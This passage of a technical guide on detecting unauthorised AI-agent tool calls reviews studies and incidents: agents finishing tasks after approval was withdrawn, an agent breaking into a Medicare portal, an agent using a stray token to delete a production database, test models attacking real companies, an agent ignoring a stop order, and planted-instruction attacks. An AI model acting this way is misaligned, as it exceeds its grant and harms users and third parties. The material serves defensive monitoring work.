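Mismatches between approvals and actions occur in widely used products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, nothing had changed since the approval, but the product did something that the approval didn't cover. In one of these cases, a user approved the command shown on the screen and Cursor also ran hidden arguments. In the other five advisories, the approval stayed in force after something had changed, for example when someone rewrote a script that a user had already approved running. Santos-Grueiro selected advisories for this kind of fault, so the collection doesn't show how common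 it is. But it is a good reason to log the request that the harness actually ran, which may differ from the text that the user approved.

### Changed arguments under an old key or a new one

An idempotency key can expose some changed calls without any grant. If the agent retries INV-204 with the extra 400 dollars added, the result depends on which key the harness attaches:

```
attempt 1   key K-61   500 dollars   card charged, no answer

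attempt 2   key K-61   900 dollars   error: same key, different fingerprint
   or       key K-62   900 dollars   card charged again
```

The old key exposes the change, while the new one hides it and C-17 pays 1,400 dollars in total.

The fingerprint also can't show which version the clerk approved. If the agent had sent 900 dollars first, the service would have accepted it and then refused the correct request for 500. A mismatch is therefore a reason to check the grant, but it doesn't prove that the later call is the wrong one.

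The harness can catch a second call made with a new key by tying each operation to a grant. It stores G-12 with op-204, and a second operation under G-12 fails, whatever its key, because the grant has no uses left. The harness can also compute the key from the grant's ID and the use number. A call with a changed amount then still gets the old key, and the service reports the mismatch.

### CapLease and the reuse of one confirmation

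Some permission systems issue a token for each approved call and cancel it after one use. In the preprint *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (August 2026), Xu, Fan and colleagues argue that this doesn't limit how often an agent can act on one approval. In their example, a user confirms a 500-dollar transfer and the system issues a token. The transfer succeeds but the acknowledgement never arrives, so the agent asks to make the transfer again. Because the first token has been used, a system that tracks only tokens issues a second for the same confirmation, and the money moves twice even though each token worked only once.

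Their remedy, CapLease, counts uses of the confirmation instead of uses of the token. It starts by defining what the user authorised:

*action = (user, operation, complete arguments, target resource)*

*authorisation = (action, confirmation, number of uses)*

The definition leaves out the agent carrying out the action, the session, the task, and the current versions of the policy and tool description. CapLease stores these separately as limits on where the authorisation is valid. A restarted agent or a subagent therefore draws on the same count as the original agent and can't start a new one.

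The ledger allows only one record for each pair of action and confirmation, so a repeated request returns the existing record. If the user wants a second 500-dollar transfer, a new confirmation creates a new authorisation. If the approval screen loses its connection and prompts the user again, it has to return the original confirmation's ID, because a new ID would create a second authorisation for the same decision.

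Each use then goes through three states:

| State | Meaning | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | The use is available | The user can revoke it, or a program can claim it |
| Prepared | One program has claimed the use and received an idempotency key | The program sends the call, and any retry uses the same key |
| Committed | A receipt with the matching key has come back | Nothing further |

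Each use moves from "issued" to "prepared" atomically, so if eight programs try to claim the same use at once, at most one succeeds. CapLease computes the idempotency key by hashing the record's ID, the use number and the tool's name. If the program crashes after the card is charged, it finds the use still marked "prepared" when it restarts and resends the call with the same key.

CapLease is designed to keep three totals at or below the number of uses the user approved: uses issued, uses claimed and effects at the service. Its ledger can enforce the first two limits, but the third depends on the service honouring the idempotency key.

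Xu and colleagues first measured how often agents propose repeating an action. They tested models from three families on 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome, running each combination three times, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agents proposed an equivalent call again in 4,036 runs (39.8%). The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a delegation or restart. In all 4,036 cases, the system that tracked only tokens rejected the old token and then issued a new one.

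These rates aren't comparable with Li's duplicate rates, because Li counted effects and the CapLease study counted proposals. The 39.8% is best read as how often a permission system will receive a repeated request, and many of those requests might never lead to a second charge.

A second test used 282 matched workflows to compare CapLease with partial protections and with SUDP, an earlier design that issues single-use grants for exact operations. The table gives the share of cases in which each fault got through:

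| Protection | Unauthorised first action | Changed arguments | New token for a used authorisation | Repeated use of one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Count of uses only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Permission check and CapLease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows show why a detector needs to both check permissions and count uses. A permission check on the first call misses later changes and repeats, and a use count only limits how often an action runs, even if nobody should have approved it.

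In 12,000 further trials, Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the process at twelve points. No used authorisation became available again, no program claimed more uses than the user had approved, and no effect occurred twice, provided that the service honoured the key. Every prepared or committed operation remained recoverable, so the system did not achieve these results by refusing everything. With a service that ignored keys, effects repeated after crashes between the effect and the receipt.

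The server ledger result, in the last row of the table, is probably the most useful one for a company. CapLease gives the program a signed token that describes the authorisation. The server ledger keeps the same records and goes through the same states, but gives the program only a reference to the record. It did exactly as well as CapLease, so the protection comes from the stored count and not from anything in the token. A billing company could therefore use a database table with a uniqueness rule instead of a new token format, as long as every copy of the harness uses the same table.

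As with Xu's study of the action log, the zeros mostly confirm that the software follows its design. Two other results better show where such a system might fail. Xu and colleagues tested whether it recognised a reworded call as the same action, using 324 pairs of equivalent calls. Simple matching missed 13.9% of them, and rules written for each tool missed 0.9%, or about three pairs. When they gave the system a trusted description that wrongly labelled a tool that makes changes as read-only, unsafe actions went through in 97% of 9,584 cases.

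Refusals should include a reason. On 100 tasks that included an attack, agents safely completed 9 when refusals gave no reason, 37 when refusals gave a structured explanation, and 55 when the agents also used that explanation to make a new plan.

### Authority when a request is accepted and when it takes effect

A grant can lapse while a charge is still in progress:

```
10:00:00   harness   checks G-12: live, one use left
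10:00:01   service   accepts the charge request
10:00:20   clerk     withdraws G-12
10:01:30   service   charges the card
```

Whether this charge was authorised depends on when the service checks authority. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes services that check when they accept a request from those that check when the effect takes place. Under the first rule, the charge was authorised because the clerk's withdrawal came too late, but under the second it was unauthorised. Only the service can enforce the second rule, because the harness can't recall an accepted request unless the service offers a way to cancel it.

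He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, use the term "revoked-authority commit" for a call that succeeds after its approval has lapsed. These calls are hard to notice because the credential still works, so the service reports an ordinary success.

Benchmarks that check only the final result can also miss unauthorised calls. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench and withdrew the customer's permission when the agent was about to make its first change. Four of the five models tested made the change anyway in all three tasks, and still received full marks under the benchmark's own scoring.

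A larger experiment in the same preprint tested whether agents notice that authority has changed. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval, and the facts behind it, still held. Partway through each task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those facts. Some agents got no signal, some received a notice, and some had a tool for looking up the current status. The table counts the runs in which the agent finished the task without authority:

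| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

(Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because Anthropic's safety filter blocked some requests.) The first column is a slightly unfair test, since in 22 of the 36 runs the agents had no way to read about the change. The status tool is a better test. It helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but most of the other models rarely used it. A company that wants agents to respect a withdrawal should therefore send them a notice and have the service enforce the withdrawal in case they ignore it.

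Enforcement is harder if one system holds the approvals and another charges the cards. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval system issues a reservation, which is a short-lived, single-use permission for the exact charge. The billing service uses up the reservation in the same database transaction as the charge. The clerk can't withdraw a reservation once it has been issued. If reservations last *τ* seconds and each system's clock is within *ε* seconds of the true time, the charge can still take effect up to *τ* + 2*ε* seconds after the reservation is issued. With a 60-second reservation and clocks accurate to one second, the limit is 62 seconds.

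CapLease settles the question even earlier, when a program claims a use. The user can revoke an issued use before then, but afterwards recovery goes ahead with the existing key. The detector has to apply the company's chosen rule, or it will report charges that the company regards as valid.

To apply either rule, the detector needs the grant's history as well as its current status. If it runs on Friday and finds that the clerk withdrew G-12 on Monday, it can't classify the charge without the time of the withdrawal, the time the service accepted the request and the time of the charge in the effect ledger. The permission system should therefore record each change of status, as the action log does. Many services probably don't report when they accepted a request, and for those the nearest substitute is the time the request was sent.

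### Comparing calls with a plan of the task

Many companies won't put in the effort to write a precise grant for every task. Shavit, a researcher at the security company Silverfort, tests an automatic substitute in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, a preprint dated 4 November 2026.

Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the list of available tools, and writes a graph of the steps that the task should need. Each step has its permitted tools, any limits on their arguments that follow from the request, and the steps that must come first. The model does this before anyone reads an email or a web page, so a planted instruction can't add a step. Ordinary code then checks each call against the graph in this order:

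1. If no step in the plan uses the tool, or the steps before it aren't finished, the audit blocks the call.
2. If the arguments break the step's limits, the audit flags the call for review.
3. The audit works out which steps the call would unlock, and blocks it if they include a serious administrative action.
4. If the call shares text with a call that failed a check in the previous 30 seconds, the audit flags it.

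In one test task, the user asks who is invited to a networking event. The event's description contains a planted instruction to email an attacker, and the unprotected agent follows it. The audit blocks the email because the plan contains only calendar and contact lookups.

Shavit applied the audit to recorded runs of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions. The results come from 76 tasks held back for the final test. An attack counts as successful if the agent followed it and the audit didn't flag the first harmful call:

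| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | Not applicable |
| Tools only | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% |
| All four checks | 3.3% | 40.4% |

Most of the protection comes from the list of tools. The later checks stop a few more attacks but raise many more false alarms. If a company ran 1,000 tasks a month and attackers reached five of them, the full audit would flag about 400 harmless tasks and at most five attacked ones, so around 99% of its alerts would be false.

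Shavit found two ways to flag fewer harmless tasks. The first was to skip the audit for tools that only read the user's own data, since an attack does its damage when the agent later writes or sends something. With that change, and without the rules about the order of steps, the audit blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks and flagged 25.4%, while 4.3% of attacks reached their harmful step. The second way was to have another model review the calls that were still flagged. In one set of plans, this cut the share of harmless tasks with a flag from 27.6% to 21.1%, and the reviewer released none of 226 harmful calls. The median review took 3.6 seconds.

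The audit still allowed the call in 10.6% of its checks on malicious calls. One cause is that requests often don't determine a call's arguments, which were left open in 61% of the steps in the plans. If the request is "Charge C-17 500 dollars for INV-204", the audit would flag a charge of 900. But if the request is "Charge C-17 for INV-204", the agent has to find the amount, and the audit would allow any figure.

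The audit also cannot detect an intruder who has taken over a user's account, because the agent bases its plans on the intruder's requests and its calls fit those plans. In a simulated takeover, the audit's verdicts did no better than chance.

The attack rates may be a poor guide to current agents. They all come from replaying old logs, on the assumption that an agent gives up when the audit blocks a call. When Shavit tried a live test with the newer GPT-5.2, the unprotected agent ignored the planted instruction in all 20 runs, so the audit had no attack to prevent. One of AgentDojo's built-in defences, in which a model picks the relevant tools before the agent starts, held the attack rate to 6.5% without reducing the number of harmless tasks completed. A company with no grants should probably start with a list of tools for each task, and add limits on arguments only for writes such as charges.

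### The Medicare portal

Records help detect unauthorised calls only if someone compares them with what the agent was allowed to do. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI found the incident in August and told the government on 10 September.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, and then turned to the Medicare portal. (It was early on 19 June in Australia.)

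OpenAI emailed the agency the findings of its review. The model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

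OpenAI evidently had records detailed enough to reconstruct individual actions, down to a test file. Comparing these records with even a loose grant, such as "read published statistics on medical spending", should have exposed the unauthorised actions. If the agent used a general tool for fetching pages or running code, its calls would have passed the check on the tool. But creating a file on a government server doesn't fit the permitted arguments or target.

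The delay came in several stages:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 55 at most |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 89 |

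The longest stage came before anyone at OpenAI knew about the access. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI found it while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs after its agents' attack on the software platform Hugging Face in July. Apparently, nobody had examined the records until that separate incident prompted a search. Information Age reports that the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At that scale, even a good detector's alerts would need triage. If it raised a false alarm in one run per 100,000, a billion runs would produce 10,000 false alarms.

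The government's records didn't reveal the access either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look at why (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). One likely reason is that the requests came through a public page, so there was no failed login or unfamiliar account to notice.

After documenting the incident, OpenAI took another four weeks to email the agencies. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had wanted to complete its investigation and give them a detailed account, but admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that disclosure was up to the companies at the time, and that the government has since accepted recommendations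 that would require them to report such incidents immediately.

A company that runs agents could shorten the first stage by checking writes as they happen and reads in a daily job. Shavit's code took a median of about six microseconds per call, so computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. The company should also decide in advance whom to tell, because the victim's logs may expire during the investigation.

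### Calls that pass every check

A charge can match its grant in all six comparisons and still be unwanted. The simplest reason is that the grant is too broad. If the clerk allows the agent to charge any customer up to 1,000 dollars for an overdue invoice, the detector won't flag the 900-dollar charge on INV-204, because the permission covers it. Broad permissions are convenient but can cause damage, as they did at the software company PocketOS, where an agent could use a credential that covered far more than its task.

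The other reason is an instruction planted in text the agent reads. Suppose an attacker sends an email saying that C-17 has agreed to pay another $400, and the agent adds it to the bill. The caller, tool, target and lifetime are correct, and the amount is under the limit. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with authority uses it for someone who has none. Surapani and colleagues describe planted instructions as a way for untrusted text to borrow the user's authority. CapLease doesn't protect against this if it happens before the authorisation exists. When Xu and colleagues made their system treat outside text as if it came from the user, unsafe actions went through in 94% of 9,584 cases.

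Narrower grants help with both problems. With the original G-12, which allows exactly 500 dollars, the attacker's email couldn't have raised the charge without triggering an alert. Recording which document led to each argument also helps, but mainly after someone has become suspicious. A detector that flagged every charge influenced by outside text would flag nearly all of them, because an accounts agent normally learns what a customer owes by reading invoices and emails.

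## Detecting calls made in the wrong environment

Grant G-12 specifies the card on file for C-17 but not which copy of the billing system the agent may use. Many companies run test, staging and production copies of a system (staging is for trying out changes before release), and all of them may accept the same call, so the detector has to determine which copy each call reached. An accident in April 2026 at PocketOS, whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental companies, illustrates the problem.

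### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, both published accounts of the accident. Crane gives the founder's version in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it hit a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. The agent found a Railway access token in a file unrelated to the task and sent one deletion request, which removed the production database.

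Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the main facts. The agent found the token on the user's machine, and Railway's interface treated the request like one from any other script.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April | The agent deletes the production volume |
| Saturday 25 April | Crane publishes his account, with PocketOS running on a three-month-old backup |
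| Sunday 26 April | Crane reports that Railway has recovered the data |
| Tuesday 28 April | Railway publishes its account and says that it has made such deletions reversible for 48 hours |

Crane's first post, which described three months of lost bookings, is out of date because the data was later recovered. He had believed that the only newer backups were in the deleted volume, but Railway also kept offsite copies for disasters. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both confirmed the recovery, which took 30 minutes once they were in contact.

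The two companies disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and says that Railway didn't let customers limit a token to an operation, an environment or a resource. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single environment, but concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. This token covered everything in the account. But if the domains belonged to production, even a token limited to production could presumably still have deleted the production volume.

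Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The reply is poor evidence of the cause, since a model may misreport why it acted. The token, the request and the deleted volume are much better evidence, and both companies agree on them.

### Why a search for duplicates finds nothing

In the terms used for INV-204, the accident looks like this:

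```
task        fix a credential problem in staging
attempt 1   delete volume 3d2c42fb, valid token
effect 1    volume deleted
observed    success
```

With one attempt and one effect, there is no duplicate to find, and an idempotency key would have made no difference.

The request gave the volume's ID but no environment, so nobody could tell from its text alone that it would reach production. The agent sent it from a command line, so the harness might not have recorded it as a deletion. A log of tool names would show only that the agent ran a command.

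### Establishing which environment a call reaches

The detector can take the environment from three sources:

- **The credential.** The service knows which accounts and environments a credential can reach. A prefix such as "sk_test" is a useful hint, but it's safer to ask the service.
- **The endpoint.** The address identifies the environment only if each environment has its own.
- **The resource's registered owner.** The service, or the team that runs the company's systems, keeps a register of which environment each volume, database or customer record belongs to.

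A check for wrong-environment calls shouldn't use the agent's own label for the environment, because an agent that is wrong about where it is will probably write the wrong environment in its notes and arguments too. Resource names are also weak evidence, since someone may have attached a volume called "staging-copy" to the production system.

The three sources can be combined by treating each one as a set of possible environments:

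*reachable = credential ∩ endpoint ∩ resource*

The symbol ∩ means the environments that the sets have in common. The call passes if exactly one environment remains and it's the one in the grant, so G-12 needs an extra line that says "environment: production". Here is how the rule applies to three calls:

| Call | Credential | Endpoint | Resource | Grant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal of INV-204 with the live credential | Production | Either | Either, as C-17 exists in both copies | Test | Fails |
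| PocketOS deletion, if the task had a staging grant | Either | Either | Production | Staging | Fails |
| Deletion of an unregistered volume with a broad token | Either | Either | Unknown | Staging | Unresolved |

Checking the credential reveals the fault on INV-204, but at PocketOS only checking the resource does. A detector that checked just one of the three would miss one of these accidents. If a write can't be undone, an unresolved result should block the call. A company with many broad tokens will get many unresolved results at first, but those results also show which tokens to replace.

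The harness can run this check before sending a call only if the credential the call will use is known in advance. At PocketOS, the agent found a token itself and wrote its own request, so a check on the harness's stored credential would have examined the wrong one. If an agent can run arbitrary commands, the check has to run either in a gateway that all the agent's traffic passes through or at the service.

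Railway's code for delayed deletions does part of this. In an excerpt that Abdelwahab published, the code looks up a volume by both its ID and its environment's ID, and returns an error if it finds no match. A request that specified staging would therefore fail if the volume existed only in production. This protects against a wrong volume ID but not against a caller that supplies the production environment's ID, so the service still needs to check that the credential permits access to that environment.

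### Environment in the key or in the fingerprint

When an environment error involves a second call, the design of the idempotency key matters. Suppose a developer asks for a rehearsal of the INV-204 charge. The harness creates op-204 and charges a made-up card in the test copy. An hour later the agent repeats op-204, but by then the harness has loaded the production credential, and nobody has approved a real charge.

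The harness could include the environment in the key itself:

*key = H(op-204, environment)*

The production call then gets a different key from the rehearsal, so the billing service treats it as new and charges the real card. Alternatively, the harness could leave the environment out of the key and have the fingerprint include it:

*key = H(op-204)*

*fingerprint = H(arguments, environment)*

The production call now has the old key but a different fingerprint, which raises a conflict. This check works only if both environments share a key store. If each has its own, production has no record of op-204 and charges the card.

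| Design | Separate key stores | Shared key store |
|---|---|---|
| Environment in the key | Real card charged | Real card charged |
| Environment in the fingerprint | Real card charged | Conflict, no charge |
| Environment in neither | Real card charged | Test receipt returned, no charge |

This table is derived from the usual rules for keys, not from an experiment. The result in the last cell is harmless here, but if the user also wanted the real charge, it would be a merge and no real payment would be made.

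Test and production copies normally have separate databases, so the company probably can't rely on the billing service to report the conflict. A fingerprint built from the request body also won't include the environment, since the body is the same in both. Instead, the harness can keep a shared store that records one environment for each operation, and block attempts to send that operation anywhere else. A rehearsal and the real charge then need separate operation IDs, each with its own grant.

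Including the environment in the key is more convenient if the same job should run in every environment. A release might go to staging on Monday and to production on Tuesday, and a key without the environment would raise a false alarm on Tuesday. But with the environment included, the key no longer helps catch a release that reaches production by mistake.

Neither design catches a *first* call to the wrong environment, such as the PocketOS deletion, because there is no earlier record to conflict with. The main check therefore has to compare the call with the grant, and the fingerprint is a useful backup for repeated calls.

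### The right tool on the wrong target

An agent that confuses two environments has chosen a suitable tool and applied it to the wrong thing. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, studied this type of error more generally in a preprint from June 2026. An entity here is anything a call can act on, such as a person, a document or a customer account. In their notation, *t* is the chosen tool, *ê* the chosen entity, and *t\** and *e\** the correct ones:

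*entity binding failure = (t = t\*) and (ê ≠ e\*)*

In one example, an agent asked to email Alex about a launch correctly picks the email tool but writes to the wrong Alex.

One study built 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking. Some had one obvious target, while others had several people with the same name, several versions of a document or no way to tell which target the user meant. The study ran five models with six methods on every task, for 1,800 runs. In four of the methods, the agent was expected to act on a specific target. In the other two, it could ask a question or take no action.

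| Method | Wrong tool | Wrong entity | Task completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 0% | 26.0% | 74.0% |
| Show only tools related to the request | 0% | 24.0% | 75.0% |
| Show only tools needed for the next step | 0% | 25.7% | 74.3% |
| Show a list of possible entities | 0% | 26.0% | 74.0% |
| Act only if confident | 0% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Act only with recorded evidence for the target | 0% | 0% | 26.0% |

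A detector that checked only which tool the agent called would have found nothing in any of these runs. Giving the agent a list of possible targets didn't help. The list included the right target whenever one existed, but the agent still had to choose from it.

The confidence method requires the best candidate's score to exceed one threshold and its lead over the second-best to exceed another. If two customers called Meyer score 0.90 and 0.88, the higher score might exceed the first threshold, but the lead of 0.02 probably wouldn't exceed the second, so the agent would ask which customer the user meant. In the experiment, Suresh Babu and Indukuri implemented the method with instructions to the model rather than with calibrated scores.

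Compared with acting directly, the confidence method prevented wrong actions in 26% of runs but also prevented correct ones in about 42%, or roughly 1.6 correct actions for each wrong one. Suresh Babu and Indukuri report that neither cautious method asked unnecessary questions, but they counted questions as unnecessary only in tasks with one plausible target. The agents that acted directly made no errors in the tasks with similar document versions or similar customer accounts, so caution may have helped very little in those tasks.

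The 26% is also a poor estimate of how often agents choose the wrong target in real work, because it depends heavily on two kinds of task. In calendar tasks where the right event depended on timing, direct action was wrong every time. In tasks with no identifiable target, the rules counted any action as wrong, and the direct method gave the agent no chance to ask. All the tasks were single steps, and none involved payments or infrastructure.

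If the grant is for staging, the harness can remove every production resource from the list before the agent chooses, which takes less effort than asking which resource is meant. Otherwise, a staging volume and a production volume with the same name might look equally plausible to the agent. The agent can still pick the wrong volume within staging, so the harness should record the ID of the chosen resource and the evidence for choosing it, as the last method in the table requires.

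### A production database used as a disposable one

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 wiped the database behind a personal website within ten minutes while repairing the database's structure, according to a developer's first-hand Reddit post quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). Antipov (2026) retells the post in more detail in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands on its own.

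The agent used Prisma, a tool for changing the structure of databases. To plan a change, older versions of Prisma need a scratch copy called a shadow database, which they wipe at the start of each run without a confirmation prompt. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address for the shadow database. Prisma reset all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the project's old change files didn't include them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. These details come from the developer, and nobody appears to have checked the cause independently.

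The basic environment check would have passed this call, because the developer had allowed the agent to work on production and the call went there. The error was in the role the agent gave the database, so the detector has to compare each address in a call with the environment that address's role requires. A shadow database has to be disposable, so the harness can block any call that uses a registered production address for one.

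The command was also easy to mistake for a read, because the name "prisma migrate diff" sounds like a comparison and the deletion was a side effect of one option. A detector that sorted commands into reads and writes by name could skip the check.

Prisma's maker has since changed the tool. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes what seems to be the same accident and promotes Prisma 8, which plans changes without a shadow database. Each database also stores a marker for the version of its structure. A planned change specifies the version it starts from, and Prisma won't run it on a database with a different marker.

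A marker inside the database is useful because it's still there if someone copies the wrong address into a settings file. But Prisma's marker identifies a version, not an environment. If staging and production have the same structure, a change meant for staging would presumably pass the check on either database. A company could add its own marker, such as a protected record containing the word "production", and have its tools read it before every write.

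### Tests that reached real systems

In the reverse case, an agent believes it's in a test while its calls reach real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three such incidents on 30 July. In the test exercises, the models had to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of text. The exercises ran in environments from Irregular, an outside company that tests models. These environments should have had no internet access, and the models were told in the prompt that they had none, but it was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

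| Model | What it reached |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company's systems, including credentials and several hundred rows of production data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 real systems that ran software it had published, and further systems at a security company |
| An internal research model | One company's internet-facing application |

The first incident began because the fictional company had the same name as a real website. The problem resembles the one with the two Alexes, except that the agent should not have been able to reach the real company.

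Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing records of 141,006 of its own past evaluation runs. It began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything.

Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Spot checks are therefore not enough, and software has to search the records for any connection to an address outside the test network.

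The models' own judgement would have been an unreliable way to detect the wrong environment. Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real but carried on. Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet but decided it was not, partly because it took the systems' 2026 date as a sign that the environment was staged. The internal model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic notes that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence that newer models are safer.

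Meta had a similar incident. It said that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of its models internet access during a test, and that the model then got into a third-party service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* first reported the case and identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. One of its unnamed sources said that the model had changed the other company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident (Fortune, 2026) and planned to publish more once it had established the facts (Ticong, *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026).

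Google confirmed a case in September. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes a press report that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, again during a test that Irregular ran. The public learned of it about four months later, though Google may have known earlier.

Irregular's involvement in all these cases suggests that a shared test environment can spread one fault to several companies. Even a company that keeps good records of its own model may rely on the supplier's description of the network. A company that buys such tests should check from inside the environment that outside addresses are unreachable, and repeat the check whenever the supplier changes something.

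### What a log finds and what separation prevents

A log can reveal a call in the wrong environment, but usually only after the damage. Separate credentials and networks can stop the call from getting there in the first place:

| Case | What a log could reveal afterwards | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| INV-204 rehearsal | A receipt from the production account | A test harness that has no production credential |
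| PocketOS | A staging task that deleted a production volume | No production token on a machine that the agent can read |
| Claude Opus 5 | A live database's address used for a disposable one | A separate database and no access to the live one |
| Cybersecurity tests | Connections to addresses outside the test | A closed network, checked before the test starts |

Most companies should start with separate credentials, because these work even when the agent is wrong about which environment it is in. The separation has to cover every credential the agent can find, not just those it was given. PocketOS had instructions against destructive actions, but the agent could still use the token in the unrelated file. Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and keeps none on disk. He also claims its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for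 an agent to go rogue. That seems too strong, since an agent that can run commands could ignore those tools and use any other token it finds.

Separation can fail too. Anthropic says that OpenAI's models escaped their test through a previously unknown vulnerability, so in that case the network was at least meant to stop them. Outgoing connections are worth logging even on a closed network, where a single successful connection justifies an alert. This is one of the few detectors that should produce hardly any false alarms. Anthropic says that real-time monitoring and more careful checks of internet access would have helped it find its own problem sooner.

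Reversible deletion gives a detector more time. After the PocketOS accident, Railway (2026) extended its 48-hour recovery period, which had covered only deletions from its dashboard, to deletions made through its programming interface. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the interface deleted volumes immediately.

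The recovery period helps only if someone notices the fault before it ends:

*time until the next check + time until someone responds < recovery period*

The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour period would have ended on Sunday afternoon. A nightly job would have raised an alert in time, but staff who read alerts only on weekdays would have seen it too late.

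## Detecting too many calls

A call can reach the right environment, match its grant and carry its own idempotency key, yet still be one of far too many. The forty customers whom the agent charges instead of C-17 are one example. Loops and needless lookups are others. A rule that finds one kind of excess usually misses the rest, so the detector needs four:

| Kind of excess | Example | What to count |
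|---|---|---|
| The same call again and again | The agent sends the INV-204 charge ten times | Attempts per operation |
| A loop with small changes | The agent searches for the invoice under one wording after another | Similar successive calls with no change of state |
| Many distinct writes | The agent charges forty customers | Effects per grant |
| Too many reads | The agent downloads every customer's file to find one address | Calls, cost and records returned per task |

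A limit on attempts can be a small fixed number, such as three. A limit on effects is just as simple if the grant includes a maximum, so a grant for "overdue invoices" should include one. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that in February 2026 the Meta researcher Summer Yue gave an OpenClaw agent access to her real inbox after it had worked well on a small test inbox. It deleted and archived hundreds of emails even though she told it to stop. A limit of 20 deletions, enforced outside the model, would have paused it early.

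### Finding loops

The simplest loop detector looks for a call that the agent has already made and that returns the same result as before. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, use this definition, where a call is the tool's name with its normalised arguments:

*step t is a repeat if (callₜ, resultₜ) = (callᵢ, resultᵢ) for some earlier step i*

Comparing the results of repeated calls avoids some false alarms. If the agent lists unpaid invoices before and after a charge, the second list is different, so the second call was useful. But the comparison fails for writes. If the billing service ignores idempotency keys, ten identical charges return ten different receipts, and the detector counts none of them as a repeat. For writes, the detector should therefore ignore the result and count attempts.

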